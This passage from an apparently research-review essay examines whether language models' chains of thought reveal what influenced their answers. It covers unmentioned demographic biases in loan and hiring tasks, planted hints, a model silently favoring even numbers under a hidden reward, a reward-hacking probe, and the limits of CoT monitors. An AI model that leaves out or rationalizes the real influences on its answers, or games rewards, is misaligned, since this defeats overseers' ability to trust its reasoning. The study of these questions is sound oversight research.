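Claude also approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from majority religions. In the published example, two applications differ only in one sentence about religious affiliation. Claude treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other, and cited religion in neither. Arcuschin and colleagues report this effect across 2,500 applications, with a p-value of about 0.0000009. Claude mentioned religion in 12.4 percent of the cases where its decision flipped. The search dropped religion for the other six models because those models cited it too often.

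The test probably used fewer than the dataset's 2,500 applications. Arcuschin and colleagues mark it as stopped early, and its confidence interval, from 0.4 to 7.0 points, is too wide for 2,500 pairs. It is as wide as the interval for Claude's ethnicity result, which came from 1,490 pairs.

With 1,490 pairs, the p-value implies about 125 flips, roughly 90 in favor of minority religions and 35 in favor of majority ones. As with planted hints, some flips happen by chance. If the 35 were chance flips, about 35 of the 90 probably were too, leaving 55 that religion caused. Claude mentioned religion in about 16 of the 125 flips. If all 16 were among those 55, it mentioned religion in about 28 percent of the cases where religion mattered, more than twice the published rate. Because some flips happen by chance, no single pair proves that religion or ethnicity changed that decision, and the evidence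 for an effect is that more flips went in one direction than the other.

### Intervals that include zero

The 95 percent confidence interval includes zero for 17 of the 52 biases, more likely because of how Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the intervals than because those biases have no effect. They used the Agresti–Caffo method, which treats the two sets of decisions as if they came from unrelated applications, although the decisions are paired. For the worked example, this method gives an interval from about −0.2 to 8.2 points, even though McNemar's test gives overwhelming evidence of an effect. An interval that accounts for the pairing runs from about 2.1 to 5.9 points.

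The size of the effects is less certain than their existence. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that their tests can reliably detect effects of about 4 to 5 points, but the average effect they found was 3.4 points. Smaller effects are most likely to pass the tests when chance makes them look larger, so the published sizes are probably somewhat too high. Arcuschin and colleagues call these sizes lower bounds because their criteria are strict, but strict criteria cause a search to miss real biases, not to underestimate the ones it finds.

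A follow-up on Gemma 3 12B supports the same conclusion. It covered nine concepts, with the résumés rewritten three times and each test run on the full dataset, without early stopping. The four concepts that had earlier emerged as biases had an average effect of 1.6 points, while the five that had not emerged had an average effect of 2.0 points.

### Reasoning and non-reasoning models

The reasoning model QwQ-32B and the non-reasoning model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct share a base model. On the loan task, the search found three unverbalized biases in each. Both favored minorities, but only QwQ favored women and only Qwen2.5 favored formal writing. Arcuschin and colleagues also report that the search discarded 97.0 percent of the concepts that affected QwQ's decisions because the model cited them, compared with 97.2 percent for Qwen2.5. They conclude that reasoning training may change which biases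 a model has without making it more likely to mention them. In work by Chua and Evans that they cite, reasoning models acknowledged planted cues in 59 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent for other models.

Three biases per model are too few to show that the models are equally open, and the 97 percent figures add little evidence. For QwQ, 99 concepts passed the first filter. The model cited 71 of these too often to count as unmentioned, 25 had no significant effect, and three were reported as biases. The 97.0 percent seems to include the 25 as if the model had cited them.

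Reasoning doesn't seem to reduce biases known from human psychology either. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models from four families 30 management scenarios designed to trigger such biases. The reasoning models were no less biased than their closest non-reasoning counterparts, and no model's bias fell reliably as it wrote more reasoning.

### What the 30 percent threshold discards

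The exact threshold matters little for most concepts. Only 8 percent of 1,185 results with flipped pairs had mention rates between 20 and 40 percent. The mention rates Arcuschin and colleagues report for their main examples are all below 13 percent.

A larger problem is that any threshold turns a matter of degree into a yes or no. In the hiring test, error-free English changed the interview rate by 21.5 points, but the search discarded it because the model cited it in 79 percent of responses. If the model also failed to mention it in 21 percent of the decisions it changed, the unmentioned part of the effect is about 4.5 points, more than the average bias on the search's list. Multiplying the effect by the unmentioned share, as the unverbalized adoption rate does for planted cues, would keep such cases. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) also avoids a cutoff. It estimates how much each concept affects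 the answer and how often the explanations imply that it does, then measures how well the two agree.

The search drops many concepts before measuring their effect. In the admissions task, the models cited 78 to 87 percent of the concepts so often in their original responses that the search never tested them. Grok showed no unverbalized biases in this task, but only ten of its 79 concepts got past this filter.

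A statement that the concept was "not a factor" also counts as a mention. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. If the background changed the decision anyway, it was still an unverbalized influence, but the search would discard it.

As in tests with planted hints, the judge makes mistakes, but here human labels give some idea of how many. It agreed with two of the researchers on 84 percent of 100 responses, and it more often reported a mention that wasn't there than missed a real one. In another check, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to follow a bias, either secretly or openly. The search found 34 of 40 secret biases and correctly discarded all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the judge marked the concept as cited. However, the instructions told the model to always approve one group and reject the other, which is much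 easier to detect than a shift of three points.

### Restating the number

Discarding every concept that a model mentions would be safer if mentioning an influence removed it. Kraishan's study included a small test of this using anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question pulls estimates toward itself. The average anchoring effect was 0.163, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a shift across the entire range of answers.

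When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, the anchoring effect shrank on all five anchoring questions. The average drop was only 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Kraishan notes that longer reasoning didn't reduce the effect even that much, and suggests the instruction as an easy remedy worth testing. But most of the effect remained after the models had written the number down. Restating a number also differs from admitting that it affected the estimate, and Kraishan didn't test whether admitting this would help.

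### Unintended changes in the rewritten inputs

A flip is evidence about a concept only if the two versions have no other relevant differences. To check this, Arcuschin and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate up to 100 pairs per concept on a five-point scale. They kept a concept only if at least 75 percent of its pairs scored 4 or 5, which removed 235 of 556 concepts. A human rater came within one point of GPT-5.2 on 80 percent of the pairs, which is fairly loose agreement because one point can decide whether a pair is acceptable.

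Some unintended changes remained. In the published example of a bias toward formal tone, the casual applicant wants to relax on vacation, while the formal one wants a vacation for the whole family. Gemma 3 27B may have responded to the mention of family rather than the tone.

The bias toward Spanish speakers raises a similar question, because Spanish is a skill as well as a possible sign of ethnicity. In a follow-up with four other models, adding Spanish to a résumé raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while adding French or German had almost no effect. This suggests that the models weren't simply favoring applicants who spoke another language. But each result came from only 200 résumés, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests.

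### Biases missing from the list

The search can find only biases that o3 proposes. o3 is instructed to imagine a biased or malicious person and to pay special attention to protected attributes. This may partly explain why 46 of the 52 results concern familiar demographic categories.

Other concepts on the list were never tested. The researchers couldn't vary the length of a résumé without also changing its content, or a candidate's age without changing the amount of experience, so the quality check removed both. A model might still have strong unmentioned preferences about either.

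Results also vary from run to run. In five runs of the loan task on Gemma 3 12B, the search found a gender bias every time, biases toward error-free English and formal tone four times, and a bias toward ethnic minorities only twice. Because the search varies one concept at a time, it could also miss a bias that appears only in combination with something else. The racial gap that Karvonen and Marks found, for example, depended on details about the company and on how selective the hiring was. Researchers can add concepts to the list, but they may overlook the same ones it left out.

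Contradictory answers can reveal an unmentioned influence without a list of candidate biases. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* describes asking models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. Something other than the sizes must have influenced at least one of the answers, but the contradiction alone doesn't identify it.

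## Influences that work through the written reasoning without being named

An unmentioned hint may bypass the written reasoning or work through it, and counting mentions doesn't distinguish the two. Zaman and Srivastava tested whether answers depended on chains of thought that didn't mention the hint. They claim only that omitting a hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that every chain of thought is faithful.

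The experiments used two sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy and OpenbookQA) and one of yes-or-no questions that require several facts (StrategyQA). The hint was a professor's opinion, a metadata tag containing the answer, or black squares beside the suggested option. Every test was run on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and most tests were also run on Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B. When the small models switched answers, they did not acknowledge the hint in roughly 80 percent or more of cases, and they almost never acknowledged metadata or black squares.

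### Deleting or unlearning the reasoning

The filler-token test keeps the hint in the question but replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, it depended on the text. These are the shares of unacknowledged switches that passed the test, in percent, calculated from Zaman and Srivastava's counts:

| Model and questions | Professor | Metadata | Black squares |
|---|---|---|---|
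| Gemma 3 4B, ARC-Easy | 45 | 19 | 49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Easy | 39 | 48 | 61 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, StrategyQA | 3 | 0 | 34 |
| Qwen-3-32B, OpenbookQA | 56 | 25 | 72 |
| Qwen-3-32B, StrategyQA | 12 | 0 | 47 |

Black squares give the highest figure in every row. Metadata contains the answer itself, so a model can copy it without reasoning.

If the answer stays the same when three dots replace the text, the text may still have influenced the original answer. The hint is still in the prompt, and the model may fall back on it without its argument. A changed answer is better evidence that the text mattered, though some answers may change simply because three dots are odd input that the model wouldn't have written itself.

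The second test, developed by Tutek and colleagues, alters the model instead of the text. It adjusts the model's parameters to make one step of the reasoning less probable, and the model then answers the hinted question again with no chain of thought. If the answer changes for at least one step, the chain of thought counts as faithful. The test applies only when the model originally gives the same answer with and without its reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, more than half of the usable chains of thought passed in every combination of hint and question set, including 47 of 56 on StrategyQA with the professor's hint. For Gemma, none of 83 passed in that setting.

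A text passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer, which can happen by accident because unlearning also disturbs unrelated answers. For Gemma on ARC-Easy with the professor's hint, unlearning changed 7.5 percent of the answers to other questions. If a text had five steps, and each had that chance of changing the answer by accident, 32 percent of texts would pass. The measured figure was 34 percent, so Gemma's result could be mostly noise. The same calculation for Llama-3.2-3B on StrategyQA gives 13 percent, against a measured 84 percent, so that result is hard to dismiss as noise.

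### Asking the same question many times

If the model omits the hint because it has to be selective, Zaman and Srivastava reason, it should mention the hint in some other attempt. They drew 128 samples per question and kept the n samples that followed the hint. If c of these mention it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen samples does so is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. They average this over questions.

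With the professor's hint, Gemma's score was close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-squares hints, scores barely changed as k increased. The main exception was Qwen-3-32B, whose score rose with all three hints. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, at least for the professor's hint.

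It is hard to draw so strong a conclusion from the curves. A model that mentions the hint in 10 percent of its samples, independently each time, has an 81 percent chance of doing so at least once in 16. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the chance is 1.6 percent. A steep curve and a flat one may therefore differ only in how often the model mentions the hint. A sample that names the professor also doesn't show that the model used the hint in the same way in samples that leave the professor out. The paper also attributes many omissions to tight token limits, but this test draws more samples without making them longer.

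Errors by the judge could also make the curves misleading. Zaman and Srivastava used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to decide whether a text credits the hint. It agreed with their own labels on 80 of 100 texts, but its precision was 36 percent and its recall 31 percent. These figures imply that the researchers labeled 16 texts as crediting the hint, and that the judge recognized five of them and wrongly accepted nine others. A judge that always answered "no" would have matched their labels on 84 texts.

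The judge's errors do little harm to the filler-token and unlearning tests, which use only texts that the judge classed as silent. About 87 percent of those were silent, and the results held when the researchers excluded every text containing words from the hint. But a single wrong acceptance among k samples is enough to raise faithful@k. The judge wrongly accepted nine of 84 silent texts (11 percent) as crediting the hint. If it made such errors independently on each sample, a model that never credited the hint would have a faithful@16 of about 0.84.

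The flat curves show that the judge can't be making so many mistakes with metadata and black squares. It might be making that many with the professor, because models often mention the professor without giving the opinion as a reason.

### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis, which Zaman and Srivastava take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, measures how much of the hint's effect passes through the text. It requires two chains of thought for each question, one written without the hint and one written with it. Researchers then combine each text with each version of the question and record the probability p of the hinted answer:

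direct effect = p(hint, original text) − p(no hint, original text)

indirect effect = p(no hint, hinted text) − p(no hint, original text)

The direct effect adds the hint while the text stays fixed. The indirect effect leaves the hint out but swaps in the text that the model wrote under its influence. Suppose the probabilities of answering B to the heat question are as follows:

| | Text written without the hint | Text written with the hint |
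|---|---|---|
| Question without the hint | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Question with the hint | 0.25 | 0.85 |

The direct effect is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. The total effect is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80, which exceeds their sum by 0.20 because the hint and the biased text reinforce each other. With the hint left in the question, swapping the text raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.85, or by 0.60. The text therefore accounts for half of the total effect if the hint is absent during the swap, and three quarters if it is present.

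Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor's hint had a clearly positive indirect effect in all three small models on all three question sets, using only texts without words from the hint. The direct and indirect effects were often similar in size, but the direct effect was larger for Gemma on both sets of science questions, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA. The direct effect usually dominated with metadata, while the indirect effect did with black squares. The broad pattern was the same in the filler-token results.

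In Qwen-3-32B, by contrast, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect on both question sets, meaning that the text written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely than the original text did. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a reasoning model's text may counteract hints of this kind. They had to leave Qwen out of the professor test on OpenbookQA because every chain of thought contained words from the hint, even though the judge had classed 55 of 84 switches in that setting as unacknowledged.

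A positive indirect effect could be less interesting than it looks. The chains of thought that Zaman and Srivastava print end by naming an option. If those endings stayed in place during the swap, the model may have just copied its answer from the last line.

### Many small nudges

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) examines where in the written reasoning a hint's effect builds up. The researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions, asking each one 100 times with a professor's hint toward a wrong answer and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised how often the model gave the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

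They then cut this text off after its first sentence, added the fragment to a version of the question that didn't include the hint, and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible.

Some rise was inevitable because the researchers chose texts that ended in the hinted answer, and even a text written without a hint would make its own conclusion more likely as more of it was transplanted. The real evidence is that the rise was gradual, since the curve would have jumped if the model had merely copied the last line or made one blatant error.

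In what Macar and colleagues call "nudged reasoning", a hint slightly biases each choice a model makes while writing, such as which fact to recall, how to phrase it and whether to reconsider. For example, if the hinted answer, B, starts two logits behind its only rival, it has a probability of 12 percent. If each of ten sentences then adds 0.4 logits, B ends at 88 percent, though no sentence raises it by more than 10 percentage points. The word "Wait", with which the model often begins to correct itself, appeared 30 percent less often when there was a hint, which is one measurable sign of nudging.

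On this account, the chain of thought is real but biased reasoning, and perhaps no single sentence in it is a lie.

The same researchers applied the idea to résumés, with prompts from Karvonen and Marks and the model Qwen3-8B. They grouped the sentences in the model's reasoning by meaning and measured how each group changed the chance of an interview. Remarks that a candidate's earlier job was more senior were among those that lowered the chance most. Sentences that helped a candidate tended to appear more often for Black women than for White men, but the correlation was only 0.25. In a separate regression, the presence or absence of such sentences accounted for 77.5 percent of the effect of race and gender, averaged over eight résumés, although the reasoning almost never mentions either.

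That percentage is less reliable than the transplant results because it is based on correlations between sentences and decisions. A sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is no" accompanies a rejection 99 percent of the time but causes almost none of those rejections. If the regression included such sentences, they would statistically account for part of the effect without explaining it.

Some hints seem to affect the answer all at once. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge whether the person telling an anecdote was in the wrong, with and without a cue that the person was not. They resampled the reasoning from each step and looked for steps that durably changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 points. Such a step appeared in 58 percent of responses without the cue, but in only 15 percent with it. When given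 the cue, the model agreed with it 95 percent of the time.

Du and colleagues left the cue in the prompt while they resampled, so it could have steered every new continuation to the same answer, either by biasing the argument or by bypassing it. The answer may therefore not have been settled before the reasoning began, even though it looks that way. Macar and colleagues removed the hint, so any remaining effect had to come from the text. The models and tasks also differ, and nobody has run both procedures on the same responses.

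### What a reader can detect

Written reasoning that caused the answer can still mislead its reader, as Barez and colleagues could reply. An influence that works through the text may even be harder to catch than one that bypasses it. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained a one-billion-parameter model to rely on hints that gave the correct answer. On math problems, the answer contradicted the last calculated step in 79 percent of cases when the hint had changed the answer, compared with 4 percent when it had not. A reader could spot the hint's influence from this mismatch.

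On commonsense questions, the researchers counted a mismatch when the reasoning never mentioned the chosen option, which happened in 26 percent of hint-driven answers and 7 percent of the others. More than one line of argument can support an answer to a commonsense question, so the model could write a plausible case for the hinted option. This coherent reasoning made the influence harder to detect. When the researchers replaced the reasoning behind hint-driven answers with reasoning from other questions, a trained monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82. The model was small and had been deliberately trained to rely on hints, so the rates may not carry over to larger models.

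Reading the written reasoning more closely may not help much in finding these influences. Du and colleagues asked language models to identify which steps in solutions to math problems had changed the probability of the final answer. The best model without special training scored about one-ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed.

Hints can probably influence reasoning only to a limited extent without being mentioned. According to *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), models seldom follow hints that take computation to decode, and when Gemini models did so in an experiment by Emmons and colleagues, they often wrote about the hint. A model must work out that a hint means B before it can favor a sentence that supports B, and it may need the chain of thought to decode a complicated hint.

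### Not mentioning a hint and not using the text

Whether a text names an influence and whether the influence passes through the text are separate questions, and all four combinations are possible:

| | The answer depends on the text | The answer doesn't depend on the text |
|---|---|---|
| The text gives the professor as a reason | The model cites the professor, looks for evidence for B and concludes B from it | The model cites the professor but would have answered B after any text |
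| The text doesn't give the professor as a reason | The hint tilts the argument toward aluminum, and the argument leads to B | The hint settles the answer, and the argument has no effect |

Researchers often treat an omission as proof that the influence bypassed the text. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call a chain of thought complete if, once the text is known, the prompt provides almost no further information about the answer. They present an unmentioned hint as the standard example of a failure. But suppose the biased argument about aluminum made B equally likely with and without the professor's sentence in the prompt. The text would then be complete by their definition, although it never mentions the professor. (It would still be incomplete in the sense of leaving out something that mattered.)

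Jia and colleagues offer some evidence that the two properties go together. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 percent of the answers that a hint had changed, and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3 percent. Qwen also relied more on its text according to a measure of how sensitive the answer was to the prompt and to the text. Another measure, which compares the answer with and without access to the text, put the models in the opposite order. With only two models, any measure has an even chance of matching the expected order.

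Mentioning an influence in the chain of thought also doesn't establish how it affected the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with an expert's endorsement of a wrong answer, in which 73 percent of the selected chains of thought mentioned the endorsement. The paper lists the answer's dependence on the stated reasoning as an untested assumption.

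Some measures of bypass ignore what the text says. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) scores how much more the answer depends on the model's internal states at the chain of thought's tokens than on those at control positions, and defines bypass as 1 minus this score. When intervening at either set of positions has little effect, the score is set to zero, so bypass is at its maximum even though the test has found almost nothing.

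The share of unmentioned hints is therefore a poor substitute for the direct effect. It includes hints that influenced the answer entirely through the written reasoning, much as an error node can act on an answer through labeled features, and it excludes acknowledged hints whose influence bypassed that reasoning. The two measures can therefore differ greatly in either direction.

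## Looking inside the model for influences missing from the text

When a chain of thought leaves out something that changed the answer, researchers can search the model's activations for it if they have access to them. It may be in features with readable labels or in the error nodes, which have no labels.

### Omitted from the text but present in the features

The clearest case is the cosine problem. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features to confirm that Haiku had worked backward from the user's answer of 4 to a cosine of 0.8. Haiku's written working starts with 0.8 as the cosine and multiplies it by 5, without indicating that 0.8 came from the user's answer. Checking the figure would hardly have revealed this, because the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.76, which rounds to 0.8.

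Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a second case in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. In the attribution graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the tool's output. The answer seems to have come mainly from the model's own earlier calculation.

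Features can also represent things that the text does mention. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a logic question about the decline of Chinese folk art. Gemma-2-9B wrote that folk art faced a crisis of survival, and one feature active at its answer had a description that included cultural heritage. Removing that feature together with the rest of its group made the answer less likely, so it isn't clear how much the feature contributed on its own.

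### A signal that lies mostly in the error

Evidence about the error comes from probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations that researchers train to tell two kinds of text apart. If h is the list of activations, ĥ an autoencoder's reconstruction of it and e the error, then h = ĥ + e. For a probe with weights w,

w·h = w·ĥ + w·e

The probe's score therefore splits exactly into a part that the features reproduce and a part that lies in the error.

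*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports this calculation for a reward-hacking probe on Qwen3-8B. Other researchers had trained the probe to distinguish correct code from code that hard-codes the answers to the visible tests and fails hidden ones. The probe's margin, which measures how strongly it separates the two, was 3.84. The features accounted for 1.00 of this and the error for 2.84, or 74 percent.

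Tiwari and colleagues removed the features most aligned with the probe, which flipped about a third of its classifications on the reconstructed activations but almost none on the original ones. Anyone who searched only the features for signs of hard-coding would have missed most of what the probe detected.

This is close to an influence missing from both the text and the features, but Tiwari and colleagues didn't test whether the model used the part of the signal in the error, or check whether any written reasoning mentioned the hard-coding. Their autoencoder also reconstructs the whole residual stream rather than one MLP's output, so its error isn't the same as an error node.

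### Why decodable does not mean causal

A probe can pick up anything that differs between two kinds of text, whether or not the model uses it. Suppose two internal numbers, u and v, both equal 1 when the model is about to hard-code an answer and 0 when it isn't. A probe with the score u + 3v separates the two cases perfectly. If the features capture u and the error contains v, 75 percent of the probe's margin comes from the error.

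The error has no effect on what the model does if later layers use only u, and it produces the entire effect if they use only v. The probe gives the same 75 percent in both cases, so only an experiment that changes u or v can distinguish them.

Tiwari and colleagues ran such an experiment with a different probe, one that detects true statements. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, then ranked an autoencoder's 16,384 features in two ways, by how well they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. They then removed 16 features at a time:

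| Features removed | Answers that flipped (percent) | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.002 |

The features most aligned with the probe shifted the probe's score about three times as much as features high in both rankings did, but flipped only half as many answers. The third row shows that a probe can still help researchers find causes if they also consider how active each feature is.

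In one run, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. The features pushed the answer toward "True", which isn't the same as controlling deception, and the flips didn't make the model more honest.

Researchers could settle the reward-hacking case with a similar experiment, removing the probe's direction only from the error vector and checking whether the model hard-codes answers less often.

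### Where the two remainders overlap

Whether the text mentions an influence and whether the features carry it are separate questions, which gives four combinations:

| | Carried by features | Carried by the error |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the text | The decline of folk art, in Wang and colleagues' example (they removed the features only as a group) | No case in these studies |
| Not mentioned in the text | The user's answer of 4, in Lindsey and colleagues' problem; the model's own earlier result, in the rigged-tool example of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | No demonstrated case. The closest is the reward-hacking signal of Tiwari and colleagues, whose effect on the model is untested |

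Only the bottom right cell contains influences that are both hidden in error nodes and missing from the chain of thought. We have no strong reason to think such influences are rare. To demonstrate one, researchers would have to change the error, observe a different answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions the influence. They seldom intervene on errors because they don't know what an error represents. Marks, Rager and colleagues found error nodes that affected the choice of a verb, but that task involved no chain of thought.

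In the graph for the garbled request for malicious software, almost every node on the garbled words was an error node. If a model wrote "this asks for malware" before refusing, it would be naming an influence that researchers couldn't trace in the graph, so the case would belong in the top right cell.

Many influences probably belong in both columns, as the 26 to 74 split of the reward-hacking probe suggests. The table also has no column for an influence that acts only through attention weights, which is in neither the features nor the error.

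### Scoring the mismatch between graph and text

The cases above each took a good deal of manual work. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, automate the comparison with a method called CIE-Scorer. It processes each sentence of a chain of thought as follows:

1. It selects a few tokens about which the model was uncertain and whose replacement would change the rest of the sentence or what the model does next.
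2. It builds an attribution graph from the last of these tokens, using only features at the selected tokens.
3. A neural network compresses the graph into a list of numbers, which represents the internal computation.
4. The model's activations in layer 15, averaged over the sentence and adjusted by a second small network, give another list, which represents the text.

CIE-Scorer then links adjacent sentences, and sentences with similar lists, within each version. To measure the distance between the two versions, it matches their sentences in the way that minimizes the differences in both sentences and links. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the method labels the chain of thought unfaithful.

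Shen and colleagues tested this method on reasoning by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that human annotators had labeled as faithful or unfaithful. The table compares its scores, in percent, with those of the best other method on each measure. The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms.

| Questions | Accuracy | Best other accuracy | F1 | Best other F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0 | 57.5 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
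| Common misconceptions | 78.0 | 68.0 | 71.5 | 67.3 |
| Algebra | 77.0 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 70.3 |
| Biomedicine | 78.0 | 70.2 | 79.7 | 76.2 |

CIE-Scorer did best throughout, but some of its gains are small. On the misconception questions, the accuracies of the methods that don't use attribution graphs all correspond to whole numbers out of 90, which suggests about 90 test cases. If Shen and colleagues tested CIE-Scorer on about as many, its 78 percent accuracy has a margin of error of nearly 9 points.

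A more basic problem is that people assigned the labels by reading the text. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right that human judges cannot assess faithfulness, the labels reflect which arguments looked like rationalizations. Training adjusts both networks to make the distance small for chains of thought labeled faithful and large for the others, so the distance may predict the annotators' opinions well without measuring a real gap between computation and text. The attribution graphs seem to contribute something, since average accuracy fell from 75.5 to 65.5 percent when the network that encodes them was removed.

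Error nodes play no part in the published description of CIE-Scorer, whose graphs consist of input tokens, features and outputs. The same goes for its closest predecessor, the method in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, which predicts from the shape of a graph whether a reasoning step is correct. On arithmetic, that method reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the best method without graphs. (A correct step can still be the product of a hint, so this isn't a test of faithfulness.)

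If a hint affected a sentence mainly through error nodes, a graph without them would omit most of that effect, and the score would not show the omission. CIE-Scorer could report the error share of each sentence's graph alongside the distance, so users would know when the comparison is based on very little of the model's computation.

### Removing the features that two answers share

Wang and colleagues avoid human labels. A model answers each question twice, once directly and once after writing a chain of thought. At the position of the answer, they use an autoencoder to find the features that are active both times. They remove these shared features from the direct run and measure

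Δp = probability of the answer − its probability without the shared features

They take a large Δp as a sign of faithfulness, because the chain of thought then involves the same concepts that support the direct answer. A value near zero may mean that the chain of thought is a rationalization.

Averaged over layers, Δp for Qwen3-8B was 0.92 on easy science questions, 0.64 on logic questions and 0.17 on math word problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.37, 0.15 and 0.04. Removing random unshared features usually had much less effect.

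That comparison is not entirely fair. On the logic questions, Llama had about 13 shared features but only about 4 that were active in the direct run alone, so the control, which drew on those 4, couldn't remove as many. Removing the most strongly active features, shared or not, had almost the same effect as removing the shared ones, so the test may mostly show that strongly active features matter.

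A high Δp also may not indicate faithful reasoning. If the model reaches its answer through the same features without writing anything, the chain of thought may have been unnecessary. Δp was lowest on math problems, where written reasoning probably helps most, though the direct answer may also have started with a low probability, leaving it less room to drop. The test uses only questions on which both answers agree and includes no planted hints, so it omits cases in which reasoning or a hint changed the answer.

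When Wang and colleagues remove the shared features, they leave the autoencoder's error in place. A low Δp could therefore also mean that the error was enough to sustain the answer. Their second experiment provides some evidence against this. They replaced the entire residual stream at the answer position with the shared features alone, discarding the error. On a scale where 0 is the result with an empty stream and 1 is the original probability of the answer, the shared features scored 1.05 on average, compared with 0.45 for random features.

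For Llama, however, random features scored above 0.9, so the result is weak evidence about the shared features. Later layers can also read information again from earlier tokens, where the error is still intact.

Some features in groups with a high Δp had no counterpart in the text. For the folk art question, these included a feature for Chinese names written in Latin letters and another for Chinese-to-English translation. Wang and colleagues chose the published features by hand, so these examples don't show how common such omissions are.

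They also compared Δp with CIE-Scorer's distance for Llama on logic questions and found a correlation of 0.30, which they present as a sign that the two measures are complementary. But a high Δp is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning and a large distance less faithful reasoning, so the correlation should be negative. Unless they reversed one of the scales, the two measures mildly contradict each other.

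### Turning activations into text and back

An autoencoder can describe an activation only with the features it has learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary text instead.

It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a list of activations from one token and one layer, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this description and tries to reproduce the activations. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction ĥ is close to the original h. The quality measure is

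variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions still miss 20 to 40 percent of the variation in the activations. This error, h − ĥ, is measured for a plain-English explanation much as it is for a transcoder. An ordinary chain of thought has no such measurement, because nobody tries to rebuild the model's activations from it. As with transcoders, though, the size of the error doesn't show how much the missing part matters for the answer.

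A verbalizer could score well by writing in a code that only the reconstructor can decode. Some runs that skipped the initial training on summaries produced garbled text even as the score rose. In the final versions, paraphrasing a description, reordering its points or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on what the words mean.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions to test whether they relate to what the model does. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to name a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a token from the formula, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations.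 The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

The behavior depended on the size of the reward and didn't appear in the public version of the model.

### Unmentioned suspicion of a test

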